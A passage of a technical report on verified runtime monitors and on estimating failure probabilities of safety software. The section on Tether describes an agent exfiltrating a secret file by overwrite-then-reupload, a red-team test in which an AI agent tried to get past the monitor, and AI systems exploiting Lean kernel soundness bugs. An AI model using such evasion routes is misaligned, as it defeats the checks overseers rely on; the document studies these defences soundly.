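The vehicle's braking rule assumes that the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. On a wet road, they may slow it by only 4. The vehicle then needs 14.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If it reacts 12 metres from the obstacle, it hits it at about 4.5 metres per second, even though its code computes the rule correctly. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a safety proof about a model applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate.

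In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) showed how a monitor can check this condition. They start with a proof that a model of a controller and its physical surroundings always stays safe. From the model, they derive a formula that compares two successive sensor readings and holds only if the model could have produced the change between them. As long as each new pair of readings satisfies the formula, the proof covers the system's behavior.

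Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank contains *x* litres and can hold *m*. A controller sets the net inflow *f*, in litres per second, at least once every *ε* seconds. The model allows any flow that cannot overfill the tank before the controller runs again, and the tank can drain by at most 1 litre per second. If the tank contains *x*⁺ litres after *t* seconds, the formula requires that

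- −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*) ÷ *ε*
- *x*⁺ = *x* + *f* × *t*
- 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *ε*
- neither *x* nor *x*⁺ is negative.

A theorem prover derives these conditions. It starts with the claim that some run of the model leads from the old reading to the new one. It reduces this claim to a single control cycle, solves the equation for the water level, and replaces the model's free choices with the observed values. The remaining arithmetic conditions are true for some readings and false for others, so nobody can prove them in advance. They become the monitor, which can quickly evaluate them for actual readings. Rounding errors cannot make a bad reading pass, because the monitor calculates with an upper and a lower bound for each number.

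Mitsch and Platzer derive three monitors in this way. If the tank can hold 100 litres and contains 99, and its controller runs every two seconds, the highest safe inflow is 0.5 litres per second.

- The *controller monitor* checks each decision before it takes effect. If the controller asks for 0.6, the monitor substitutes a flow that the designers have proved safe.
- The *model monitor* checks what actually happened. If the controller asks for 0.5 but a faulty valve lets in 0.6, the monitor detects the mismatch two seconds later, when the tank has already overflowed.
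- The *prediction monitor* leaves a margin for such faults. If the designers assume that the flow may be off by up to 0.1, it allows the controller to ask for at most 0.4.

A monitor that checks only whether a tank has overflowed will always be too late to prevent the overflow. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that ModelPlex detects a departure from the modelled physics as early as the physical effects allow. Recovery still depends on the fallback starting when the departure starts. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if the real system stays within a known distance of the model, the monitor checks often enough, and the fallback is safe.

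For the vehicle, the designers could assume that braking is never weaker than 4 metres per second squared and have the monitor brake at 14.5 metres instead of 12, though this would cause more needless stops. They would also need to allow for sensor noise, since a real reading will rarely match the predicted value exactly. Mitsch and Platzer warn that a monitor derived from an idealised model is safe but will trigger the fallback often.

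*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safe-distance rules for self-driving cars, describes the runtime check as completing the proof with measured values. The result therefore depends on those measurements. A lidar that always overstates distances by half a metre would pass a check on how the distance changes, because subtracting one reading from the next cancels the error.

Later work reduced what has to be trusted. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a verified chain from the physical model to the program that runs on the machine, and tried it on a commercially available robot. The chain still assumes that the physical surroundings behave as modelled, and the monitors check this at runtime. The team used three provers and checked the logic of one inside another. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a summary of the project, they also built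 a verified checker for the proofs that the first prover exports.

### Verdicts from an unfinished run

A specification may refer to readings that have not arrived yet. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a drone monitor that raises an alarm if the altitude is below 200 in the previous, current and next readings. The monitor has to wait one step before it can decide whether to raise the alarm.

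They wrote this specification in Lola, which is a stream language like Copilot but also allows references to future values. Their compiler translates it into Rust and adds annotations for the automatic verifier Viper. Viper then proves that, for input of any length, the monitor computes the right results, makes no memory errors, and eventually finishes. Verification time varied greatly, even between runs on the same monitor.

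Finkbeiner and colleagues restricted their examples to *efficiently monitorable* specifications, which need only a fixed amount of memory and give every result after a fixed number of further readings. Copilot is stricter and rejects any specification that refers to future values or needs an unlimited history. Verified monitors also exist for more expressive languages. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cites one by Schneider, Basin and colleagues for metric first-order temporal logic, whose rules can refer to individual objects and time limits.

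Some properties are impossible to monitor, because a monitor observes only the part of a run that has already happened. If a vehicle must never exceed 15 metres per second, a monitor can detect a violation when it happens. If the vehicle must eventually let a waiting pedestrian cross, a monitor can never establish a violation, because the vehicle might still stop later. Adding a 30-second limit makes this property checkable. No finite run can confirm or refute a property such as "the camera recovers from every failure, however many there are".

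*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes further limits when the system consists of several computers. If their clocks disagree, the monitor may be unable to tell which of two events came first, and therefore to check a rule about their order. Confidentiality rules may also hide some events from the monitor.

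### How long the monitor takes

The vehicle's braking rule allows 0.2 seconds before the brakes engage. If the monitor's code takes 0.1 seconds longer than planned, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels another metre before braking.

CopilotVerifier's proof does not limit how long each step of the monitor takes. The C code has no loops or recursion and uses a fixed amount of memory, so each step always ends, but how soon depends on the processor and what else it is running. Scott and colleagues relied on randomised tests as evidence that the Langley monitors would meet their time limits and would not crash in flight. Such tests can miss an unusually slow case, so engineers who want a guarantee on timing need a separate analysis of the longest time the code can take on the chosen hardware.

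The delay that Lola's developers can prove is measured in readings. If the vehicle's lidar delivers ten readings a second, a rule that needs the next reading may wait 0.1 seconds for it, half of the 0.2 seconds available, before any calculation starts. A specification can also contain a less visible delay. The thermostat checks its average before it stores the new reading, so a sudden rise in temperature has no effect until the following step. The verified C code reproduces this delay exactly.

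ModelPlex assumes that the controller and its monitors run on time, which for the tank proof means at least every *ε* seconds. The formula checks the elapsed time, so a monitor that runs late can report the delay, but only after it has occurred.

### A verified policy for software agents

Proofs about physical systems can use equations of motion, but no such equations exist for a software agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with a formally verified policy for such agents.

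In the main example, an agent may read a confidential list of servers but must not send it to an outside website. The agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites the report with the server list, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor should allow the first upload and block the second, so it cannot judge commands by their text alone.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system. A separate program holds back any network traffic. From this record, Tether infers a sequence of 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file". Every file has a label for how sensitive it is, and copying a file copies its label. In the example, the report becomes sensitive when the agent overwrites it, so the policy denies the upload. If the policy allows everything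 a command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

The policy and the program that applies it are written in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every proof. Sistla and colleagues proved some facts about all policies, such as that adding a permissive rule can never cancel a denial and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their experiments, including that if an agent starts without secret data, no data labelled secret ever enters its working memory. These results hold for any starting labels and for action sequences of any length. A language model helped write the proofs, but nobody has to trust it, because Lean would reject a faulty proof.

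All of this concerns abstract actions, which are inferred from system calls. Sistla and colleagues did not prove that inference correct, so the actions may not match what a command really did. Linux offers many ways to move data from one file to another. If the inference misses one of them, the new file keeps a harmless label and the policy allows the upload. To reduce this risk, Tether treats any program that reads one file and then writes another as having copied data between them, even if it did not.

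Sistla and colleagues tested the inference in two ways. They generated chains of file operations with a known result, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's verdict with the correct one. They also told an AI agent to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the team closed gaps, including one involving hard links, which give a file a second name. The agent had ten tasks with up to 15 rounds each, or at most 150 rounds. Even if all 150 were independent and none succeeded, that would show only that this attacker succeeds in less than about 2% of rounds.

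On recorded sessions from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and raised false alarms in 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. Claude Code's Auto Mode, an existing monitor based on a language model, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and raised false alarms in 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When Sistla and colleagues gave Auto Mode Tether's policy to follow, its false alarm rate fell to 3.5%, lower than Tether's, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks.

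If the 344 attacks were a random sample of those in scope, the formula for failure-free tests would give an upper bound of about 0.9% on the miss rate. But Sistla and colleagues refined their policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so it may do worse on new tasks. The scope also excludes the roughly 28% of sessions in one benchmark and 22% in the other that require a judgment about content, such as whether an agent has put malicious code into a file it may edit. No rule about data flows would flag such an edit, so these attacks fall into the property gap. Tether also cannot follow data through databases or background processes, although a stricter policy can block both.

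The cautious inference caused some of the false alarms. In 17 of the 74, the agent had run a command such as a search of the whole disk, which opens every file, including secret ones. Tether then treated the agent as having read them.

Other policy checkers for agents prove less about sequences of actions. Cedar, an access-control language, and OpenShell, an agent sandbox from NVIDIA, both come with tools that verify which permissions a policy grants. Sistla and colleagues note that these tools analyze one action at a time, so they cannot distinguish the first upload in the example from the second. Dogwood, from Amazon Web Services, can refer to past actions but does not label files, so its rules have to spell out each chain of copies. A rule for one copy misses a file that was copied twice, and by default the rules cover at most the previous 24 hours.

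Tether checks a single run as it unfolds, so it cannot guarantee that an agent will eventually finish its task. It also cannot precisely establish that an agent's public output would have been the same if a secret file had contained something else, because that requires comparing several runs.

| Tool | What the proof covers | Main assumptions | Timing | Can a finite run settle the property? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
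| CopilotVerifier | Each C monitor matches its specification | Clang, the LLVM model, the solver, consistent floating-point operations, well-behaved response functions | Every step ends; tests support the time limit | Yes, from past readings |
| Lola-to-Rust compiler | Each Rust monitor computes the specified results without memory errors | Viper, its solver and the Rust compiler | Fixed delay, counted in readings | Yes, if the specification is efficiently monitorable |
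| ModelPlex | The system is safe while its readings fit the verified model | Accurate readings, limited deviation from the model, a safe fallback | Assumes a check at least every *ε* seconds | Yes, from successive pairs of readings |
| Tether | The policy keeps its stated guarantees for any sequence of abstract actions | Inference from system calls, the operating system, the network proxy, Lean | No proven limit; tracing slows commands down | Only if a violation shows within a single run |

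## What a proof says about the probability of failure

Suppose the developers have proved that the vehicle's monitor computes the braking rule correctly for every speed and distance. Faulty code will then never cause a miss, provided the proof's assumptions are true. If an assumption is false, the monitor may miss one demand in a million or every demand, and the proof can't be used to tell which. A proof therefore rules out a class of failures under certain conditions but doesn't give a failure rate, and the assessor has to judge how likely those conditions are to hold.

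Aviation has long had a similar puzzle. The guidelines for aircraft software set 57 assurance objectives at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) associates these levels with failure rates of about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. It is not obvious why eight more objectives should make failures a hundred times rarer, or why one more, a stricter measure of test coverage, should make them a hundred times rarer again. Rushby adopts Littlewood's answer that assurance work makes it more likely that the software has no critical faults at all.

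### Perfection, correctness and proof

Littlewood and Rushby call software *perfect* if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it is used. This differs from being *correct*, which means meeting the written requirements. If the requirements say the vehicle's monitor should log each emergency stop once and it logs each one twice, the monitor is incorrect but may still be perfect.

Being perfect is also different from having a valid proof. Suppose the specification mistakenly divides *v*² by 100 instead of 10. Code that follows it has a valid proof, but at 10 metres per second it brakes 3 metres from the obstacle instead of 12. An unverified monitor may also happen to be perfect. A proof is evidence of perfection, and the strength of that evidence depends on the specification and the trusted base.

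The assessor has to add a separate miss rate for hazards in the property gap, such as the child on the pavement.

Whether a system is perfect does not depend on how often each kind of demand occurs, but its miss rate does. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that a probability of perfection therefore still holds for any new use with the same range of demands and the same required responses. It is also a lower bound on the probability of surviving any number of demands. To be 90% sure that a system will get through 10,000 demands, an assessor could show that it fails at most once in 100,000, or that it has a 90% probability of being perfect. Showing the latter would also make the assessor at least 90% sure that the system will get through the next million demands.

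### From imperfection to failure

A monitor can miss a demand while being perfect or while being imperfect, and the first is impossible. That leaves

probability of a miss = probability of imperfection × probability of a miss if imperfect.

Assessors rarely know either factor exactly, but they can multiply upper limits on both to get an upper limit on the product. The most cautious assumption is that an imperfect monitor misses every demand. The probability of a miss is then at most the probability of imperfection.

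In the vehicle example, after failures due to the brakes and the dirty lidar are counted, the rest of the monitor can miss at most 5 in 10,000 demands. Leaving the property gap aside, a probability of imperfection of 1 in 10,000 would meet this limit even if an imperfect monitor missed every demand. If the assessor can defend only 1 in 100, they also need evidence that an imperfect monitor would miss at most 1 demand in 20. Fifty-nine tests without a miss would support that at 95% confidence.

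Any particular monitor is either perfect or not, so Littlewood and Rushby define its probability of imperfection over all the programs that comparable developers might have written for the same task with the same methods. The probability is the share of those programs that are imperfect, weighted by how likely each was to be written. Assessors have to estimate this share from what they know about the problem and the developers' work.

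Estimating the two factors separately also requires care. Rushby notes that the judgments may be linked, because how often an imperfect program fails depends on what is wrong with it. Assuming that an imperfect program always fails avoids this problem.

A high probability of perfection may not be enough by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo consider flight software that is 90% likely to have no catastrophic faults. This could satisfy the rule that nobody should expect a catastrophe in the life of the fleet. But if the software did have such a fault and it caused failures on 1% of flights, that would be intolerable. Strigini and Povyakalo would therefore also require evidence that even faulty software rarely fails, though the evidence would not have to show a probability of failure as low as 10⁻⁹.

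### Where the figure of 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ comes from

Littlewood and Rushby think a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ is credible for a simple, thoroughly verified component. The assessor has to consider how much of the component the analysis covered, how complex the design is, and whether the formal statements and tools are sound.

The range comes from Rushby's review of what can undermine a proof. He sets aside mistaken safety requirements, because they would call the whole system's safety case into question. Among the remaining hazards, he worries most about formal statements that do not mean what their writers intended. He worries less about gaps in the analysis, such as an unverified step from the design to the running code, and least about faults in the proof tool.

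Rushby suggests that an assessor could reach about 10⁻⁴ for each of the first two hazards and 10⁻⁵ for the tool:

- Developers can challenge the formal statements by trying to prove consequences that ought to follow from them, and by running them as programs where possible.
- They can look for gaps by testing the finished code on the actual platform.
- They can use a prover whose soundness depends on a small core, or have independent programs check its proofs.

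These figures add up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about twice Rushby's target of 10⁻⁴, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. He bases the ranking on personal experience. Other people had found flaws in some of his specifications, for instance, but none invalidated a theorem he had claimed.

Littlewood and Rushby also cite the good record of aircraft software developed to the highest levels. But they admit that nobody has experience of assigning these probabilities, and their example uses the cautious end of the range, 10⁻². *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on their method, argues for about 10⁻³. None of these figures comes from counting how often verified programs were faulty.

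### Faults found in verified software

Several cases from 2026 provide some evidence on Rushby's ranking. They show that a proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with tools for proving properties of code. The tools proved every property they were given, yet the software contained defects. In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, one routine always packed two bits of the message into each coefficient. This was right for the smallest version of the scheme, whose test cases the code passed, but wrong for the larger versions. Tests with known answers for those versions revealed the mistake.

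In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build verified software, an AI audit found 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 projects, as well as six groups of specifications that contradicted each other. Some of the 38 were impossible for any program to satisfy, and others were false for the reference program, for example because they left out a limit on the permitted inputs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the two had searched independently, this overlap would suggest a total of about 40, so the audit probably found most of the faults it could detect.

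But anyone trying to prove the reference programs correct would have encountered these faults, because the proofs would have failed. The audit could not detect specifications that are consistent and achievable but wrong, like the one for FrodoKEM. *Vero* therefore shows that formal specifications often contain mistakes, but not how often such mistakes survive into verified software.

Other faults were in the trusted base or in code that the proof did not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 blog post on kirancodes.me, describes an attempt to break the compression library lean-zip. Ten AI agents had written the library and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for files under a gigabyte. The blogger removed the proofs and gave the code to a Claude agent, which tried about 106 million inputs (fuzzing). The agent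 found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it found a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files. It also found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code for Lean programs, which lean-zip's proofs assume is correct.

According to the same post, a 2011 fuzzing study of C compilers similarly found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. These results are encouraging for proof, but they do not give a failure rate, because fuzzing looks for inputs that cause failures and so does not follow the operational profile.

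Proof tools have changed most since Rushby's ranking. In 2009 he knew of no false result from a major verification system that had been used elsewhere. In July 2026, the Lean developers fixed two bugs in a week in the kernel, the program that checks every proof. Either bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

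A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed the second bug. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that the proof appeared online on 25 July and that tracing the problem to the kernel took three days. Nanoda, a separately written checker, had also accepted the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, but the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more kernel soundness problems found by AI adversarial testing.

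Both July bugs required a program designed to trick the kernel, so developers writing honest proofs were unlikely to trigger them by accident. An AI system that tries anything the checker will accept is more likely to exploit such bugs. Brossard quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". The proofs about Tether's policy depend on Lean to catch errors, and a language model helped write some of them. For proofs that AI helped write, Rushby's 10⁻⁵ for the tool now looks hard to defend, even with a second checker. Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with the corrected kernel.

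These cases support Rushby's concern about specifications and gaps, but they cannot confirm his numbers, because they are all reported faults and nobody has counted the verified programs that ran for years without failing.

### Learning from failure-free use

An assessor can strengthen a moderate belief in perfection by testing. Let *P* be the probability, before testing, that the monitor is perfect. If it is imperfect, its miss rate *q* is unknown. Suppose it handles *k* independent demands without a miss, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it will handle another *k*.

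A perfect monitor is certain to handle them all. An imperfect one handles the first *k* with probability *x* = (1 − *q*)ᵏ, and all 2*k* with probability *x*². By Bayes' rule, the chance of *k* more successes after the first *k* is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*²] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*].

This equals 1 at both extremes. If *q* is close to zero, the monitor will hardly ever miss, and if *q* is 1, the first test would have exposed it. The lowest value lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives *x* = √*P* ÷ (1 + √*P*), and the lowest value is

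2√*P* ÷ (1 + √*P*).

For *P* = 0.9, this is 0.974. The assessor does not need to know *q*, because every other value of *q* gives a better result. The limit also holds if the assessor considers many values of *q* possible. In that case *x* is the average of (1 − *q*)ᵏ, and since the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, the chance of success cannot be lower than the limit. Strigini and Povyakalo prove the general result for any number of future demands.

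The fleet of 1,000 vehicles faces about 3,000 demands a year, about as many as the 2,995 in the shortest test. An assessor who was 90% confident that the software was perfect before this test, and saw no misses in it, can be at least 97.4% confident that the whole fleet will go a year without a miss. Under the uniform prior, the chance is only (*k* + 1) ÷ (2*k* + 1), or about one half, because that prior assigns no probability to a miss rate of exactly zero.

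The guarantee weakens as the assessor looks further ahead, and eventually falls back to *P*:

| Probability of perfection before testing | Next *k* ÷ 10 demands | Next *k* demands | Next 10*k* demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

For a single demand, the gain is larger. After 2,995 successes, an assessor who was initially 90% sure that the monitor never misses can put the probability of a miss on the next demand at no more than about 1 in 76,000, compared with 1 in 2,997 under the uniform prior.

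Strigini and Povyakalo warn against combining the two approaches by giving perfection a 90% probability and spreading the other 10% uniformly over all miss rates. This prior is less cautious than it looks because, as with the uniform prior alone, a few successful tests rule out the high miss rates. In the fleet example, it puts the chance of any miss in the following year at about 1 in 54,000, compared with 1 in 38 in the worst case.

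Salako and Muhammad also stress that the worst prior depends on the claim and on the test results. For the chance of surviving another 2,995 demands, the least favourable miss rate is about 1 in 4,200. For the belief in perfection, it is a rate just above zero, which tests cannot distinguish from perfection.

A single miss caused by a design fault reduces the probability of perfection to zero, which makes the worst-case prediction useless unless the assessor has stated other beliefs. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, since people normally withdraw a supposedly flawless product when it fails. The developers can fix the fault, which creates a new product that needs a new prior. They can also show that something other than the design caused the failure, or that the fault will cause failures rarely enough to be acceptable. Littlewood and Rushby are stricter and say a component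 that fails its final assessment has to be replaced entirely.

### Doubts about the starting figure

Everything above depends on *P*, but an assessor cannot estimate it by sampling, because the population of programs that might have been written is imaginary. The closest thing to such a sample comes from an experiment like Knight and Leveson's. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) reports that 6 of the experiment's 27 versions never failed in testing. It uses the resulting 22% to illustrate its calculations, not as a realistic figure for any actual system.

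Strigini and Povyakalo suggest looking at earlier products that the same organisation made in the same way and that turned out to be free of faults. An organisation that knows what share of faults its checks usually catch could also estimate the chance that none remain. Both arguments depend on records that few organisations keep, and a new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

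Expert judgment cannot easily fill the gap. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and quickly learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters do. Experts on critical software see few products and rarely learn their true failure rates. Counting failures does not help much either, because good critical software is not expected to fail. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) therefore proposes an experiment to test whether confidence in the absence of faults leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation.

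Until such data exist, Strigini and Povyakalo think the method is most useful to organisations with good internal records and to regulators checking how much a supplier's claim depends on its choice of prior. An assessor can also work backwards from the required confidence to the prior it needs, then judge whether the evidence supports that prior. To be 95% confident after the 2,995 tests that the fleet will get through its first year, the assessor needs a prior probability of perfection of about 82%.

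Nobody can confirm that a past product was perfect, only that it ran for a long time without failing. Testing the new product may not show whether it is perfect either. A run of 2,995 successes raises the probability of perfection from 90% to 99.4% if an imperfect monitor would miss 1 demand in 1,000, but only to 90.03% if it would miss 1 in a million. Littlewood and Rushby cite work in which belief in perfection grows as a product runs longer without failing. Zhao and colleagues found that in the worst case this belief does not grow, however long the product runs without failing.

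They solve this by claiming something slightly weaker. They call a system *quasi-perfect* if its failure rate is so low that it will probably never fail in its lifetime, or in the lifetime of its fleet. For a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years, a rate of 1 failure in 10,000 demands gives a 99% chance of no failures. The vehicle fleet would face 30,000 demands in ten years, so the same chance requires a rate of about 1 in 3 million. If the 90% belief in the vehicle example is in quasi-perfection at this rate, the guaranteed chance of a year without a miss falls only from 97.4% to 97.3%.

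Tests can also raise belief in quasi-perfection, though slowly. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, quasi-perfection means a failure rate of at most one in a million. The assessor gives 90% to perfection and 7.4% to failure rates above about 1 in 730. The worst place for the remaining 2.6% is just above one in a million. The probability that the system is not quasi-perfect then falls as follows:

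| Demands without a failure | Upper limit on the probability that the system is not quasi-perfect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00013% |

The first few thousand tests rule out the higher failure rates. The remaining doubt concerns rates close to one in a million, and removing it takes millions of tests. Unlike perfection, quasi-perfection depends on the operational profile, because it is a claim about a failure rate. The assessor therefore cannot assume that it holds for a vehicle that drives in different conditions.

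## Calculating the failure rate of the monitored system

An assessor might multiply the controller's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate to check whether the whole vehicle meets its limit of one accident per million hours. The result can be badly wrong if testers measured the miss rate on demands other than the hazards this controller creates.

Suppose that both the controller and the monitor fail only in heavy spray, and that 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in spray. In those encounters, the controller fails to brake 1 time in 100 and the monitor fails 1 time in 10. Across all weather, the controller therefore fails in 1 encounter in 10,000 and the monitor in 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these two figures gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 10 million encounters. The true rate is 1% × 1% × 10%, or 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times higher.

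Neither failure causes the other here, and within the spray the two are independent. They coincide because the same weather makes both components more likely to fail.

### Programs that fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by separate people fail independently, as engineers had once hoped. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and did not discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

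Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of a million further tests. If all the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of those tests. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255, and eight failed together on two of them.

Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and some students made the same mistake of forgetting one of the two cases. This caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37, and the first failed every test that the second failed. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier users had debugged. They warned that their result came from a single, fairly small program and might not extend to others.

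*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs that voted on the answer failed, on average, about a tenth as often as single programs. But some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not show how reliable any particular group is.

Programs written by AI also tend to fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding agents, varying the agent, model and programming language. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures.

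In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all the programs. A developer who uses one model to write both a controller and its monitor therefore has little reason to expect them to fail independently.

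### Difficult demands

Littlewood and colleagues describe a model by Eckhardt and Lee that explains these results. The *difficulty* of a demand *x*, written θ(*x*), is the probability that a program would fail on it if we picked the program at random from all those that developers might have written. On any given demand, two separately written programs fail independently, so they both fail with probability θ(*x*)². But nobody knows which demand will come next. Averaged over the operational profile,

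probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if all demands are equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the demand is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. A demand may then have one difficulty, θA, for programs developed by method A and another, θB, for those developed by method B. The result becomes

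probability that both fail = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods. In the spray example, the product of the means is 10⁻⁷ and the covariance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, so the covariance accounts for 99% of the joint failures. The covariance can also be negative. If only the monitor's lidar failed in spray and only the controller's cameras failed in low sun, the monitor and controller would fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

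Assessors can rarely use this formula because the covariance is unknown. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, think that measuring the dependence between two channels is about as hard as measuring how often they fail together. Some assessors instead multiply pessimistic figures and hope that the pessimism makes up for the dependence. In another paper, Littlewood and Povyakalo formalize this practice. The assessor must state the probability that the dependence is no worse than independence would be.

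### A channel that may be perfect

The British reactor Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults. Littlewood and colleagues report that the original target for this system was at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The regulator accepted 1 in 1,000 after a study found that the risk would still be tolerable. The secondary system is hardwired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

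In the early 1990s, either Littlewood or Rushby worked on assessing these two systems, which led to the idea of combining a failure probability for the complex channel with a probability of imperfection for the simple one.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *pA* be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *pB* the probability that B is imperfect. Assume for now that the assessor knows both numbers. Since either channel can make the system safe, there are four possibilities on each demand:

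| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe | The system may fail |

The system can fail only in the bottom right cell. Littlewood and Rushby's proof then takes four steps:

1. P(system fails) = P(system fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect).
2. The first factor is at most 1, so P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
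3. The right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
4. B's imperfection has no bearing on whether A fails on this demand, so this equals P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect), or *pA* × *pB*.

Replacing the first factor with 1 means assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so a B that fails on one demand in a million is treated the same as one that fails on every demand.

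The fourth step would be wrong if *pB* were B's failure probability. Zhao and colleagues explain why with two urns. One urn contains every possible demand, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other contains every program that B's developers might have written, with a black ball for each program that isn't good enough. The draws from the two urns are independent. But whether B *fails* also depends on the demand drawn from the first urn, which determines whether A fails, so the two failures may not be independent.

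The monitor in the spray example is certainly imperfect, so *pB* is 1 and the bound on joint failures is the controller's own failure probability, 1 in 10,000. The bound is valid, but it is ten times the true figure of 1 in 100,000 because it doesn't account for the failures the monitor catches. The theorem is useful only for a monitor that has a good chance of being perfect.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a version for a channel that may be quasi-perfect, with a failure rate of at most ε. If *pB* is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

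ε × (1 − *pB*) + *pA* × *pB*.

The added term allows for the possibility that all of a quasi-perfect channel's rare failures happen on demands where A fails too.

### Common causes and claim limits

In practice, the assessor does not know *pA* and *pB*, and evidence about one may change their opinion of the other. If A fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would count against B as well.

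Suppose the assessor thinks the requirements are equally likely to be clear or confusing. If they are clear, *pA* is 10⁻⁴ and *pB* is 10⁻³. If they are confusing, both are 19 times as high. The mean values are then 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and their product is 10⁻⁵. But the mean of the product is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, because the two high values occur together.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that beliefs about the two channels become linked only through causes common to both, such as a shared mechanism or a misread requirement. They therefore set aside a probability *C* for common causes, and assume that any such cause makes A fail and B imperfect. They treat the assessor's remaining beliefs about the channels as independent. If *PA* and *PB* are the assessor's mean values for *pA* and *pB*, then

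P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *PA* × *PB* ≤ *C* + *PA* × *PB*.

They consider 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *PA* and 10⁻² for *PB* to be plausible and cautious values. The result is

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵,

or one failure in 50,000 demands.

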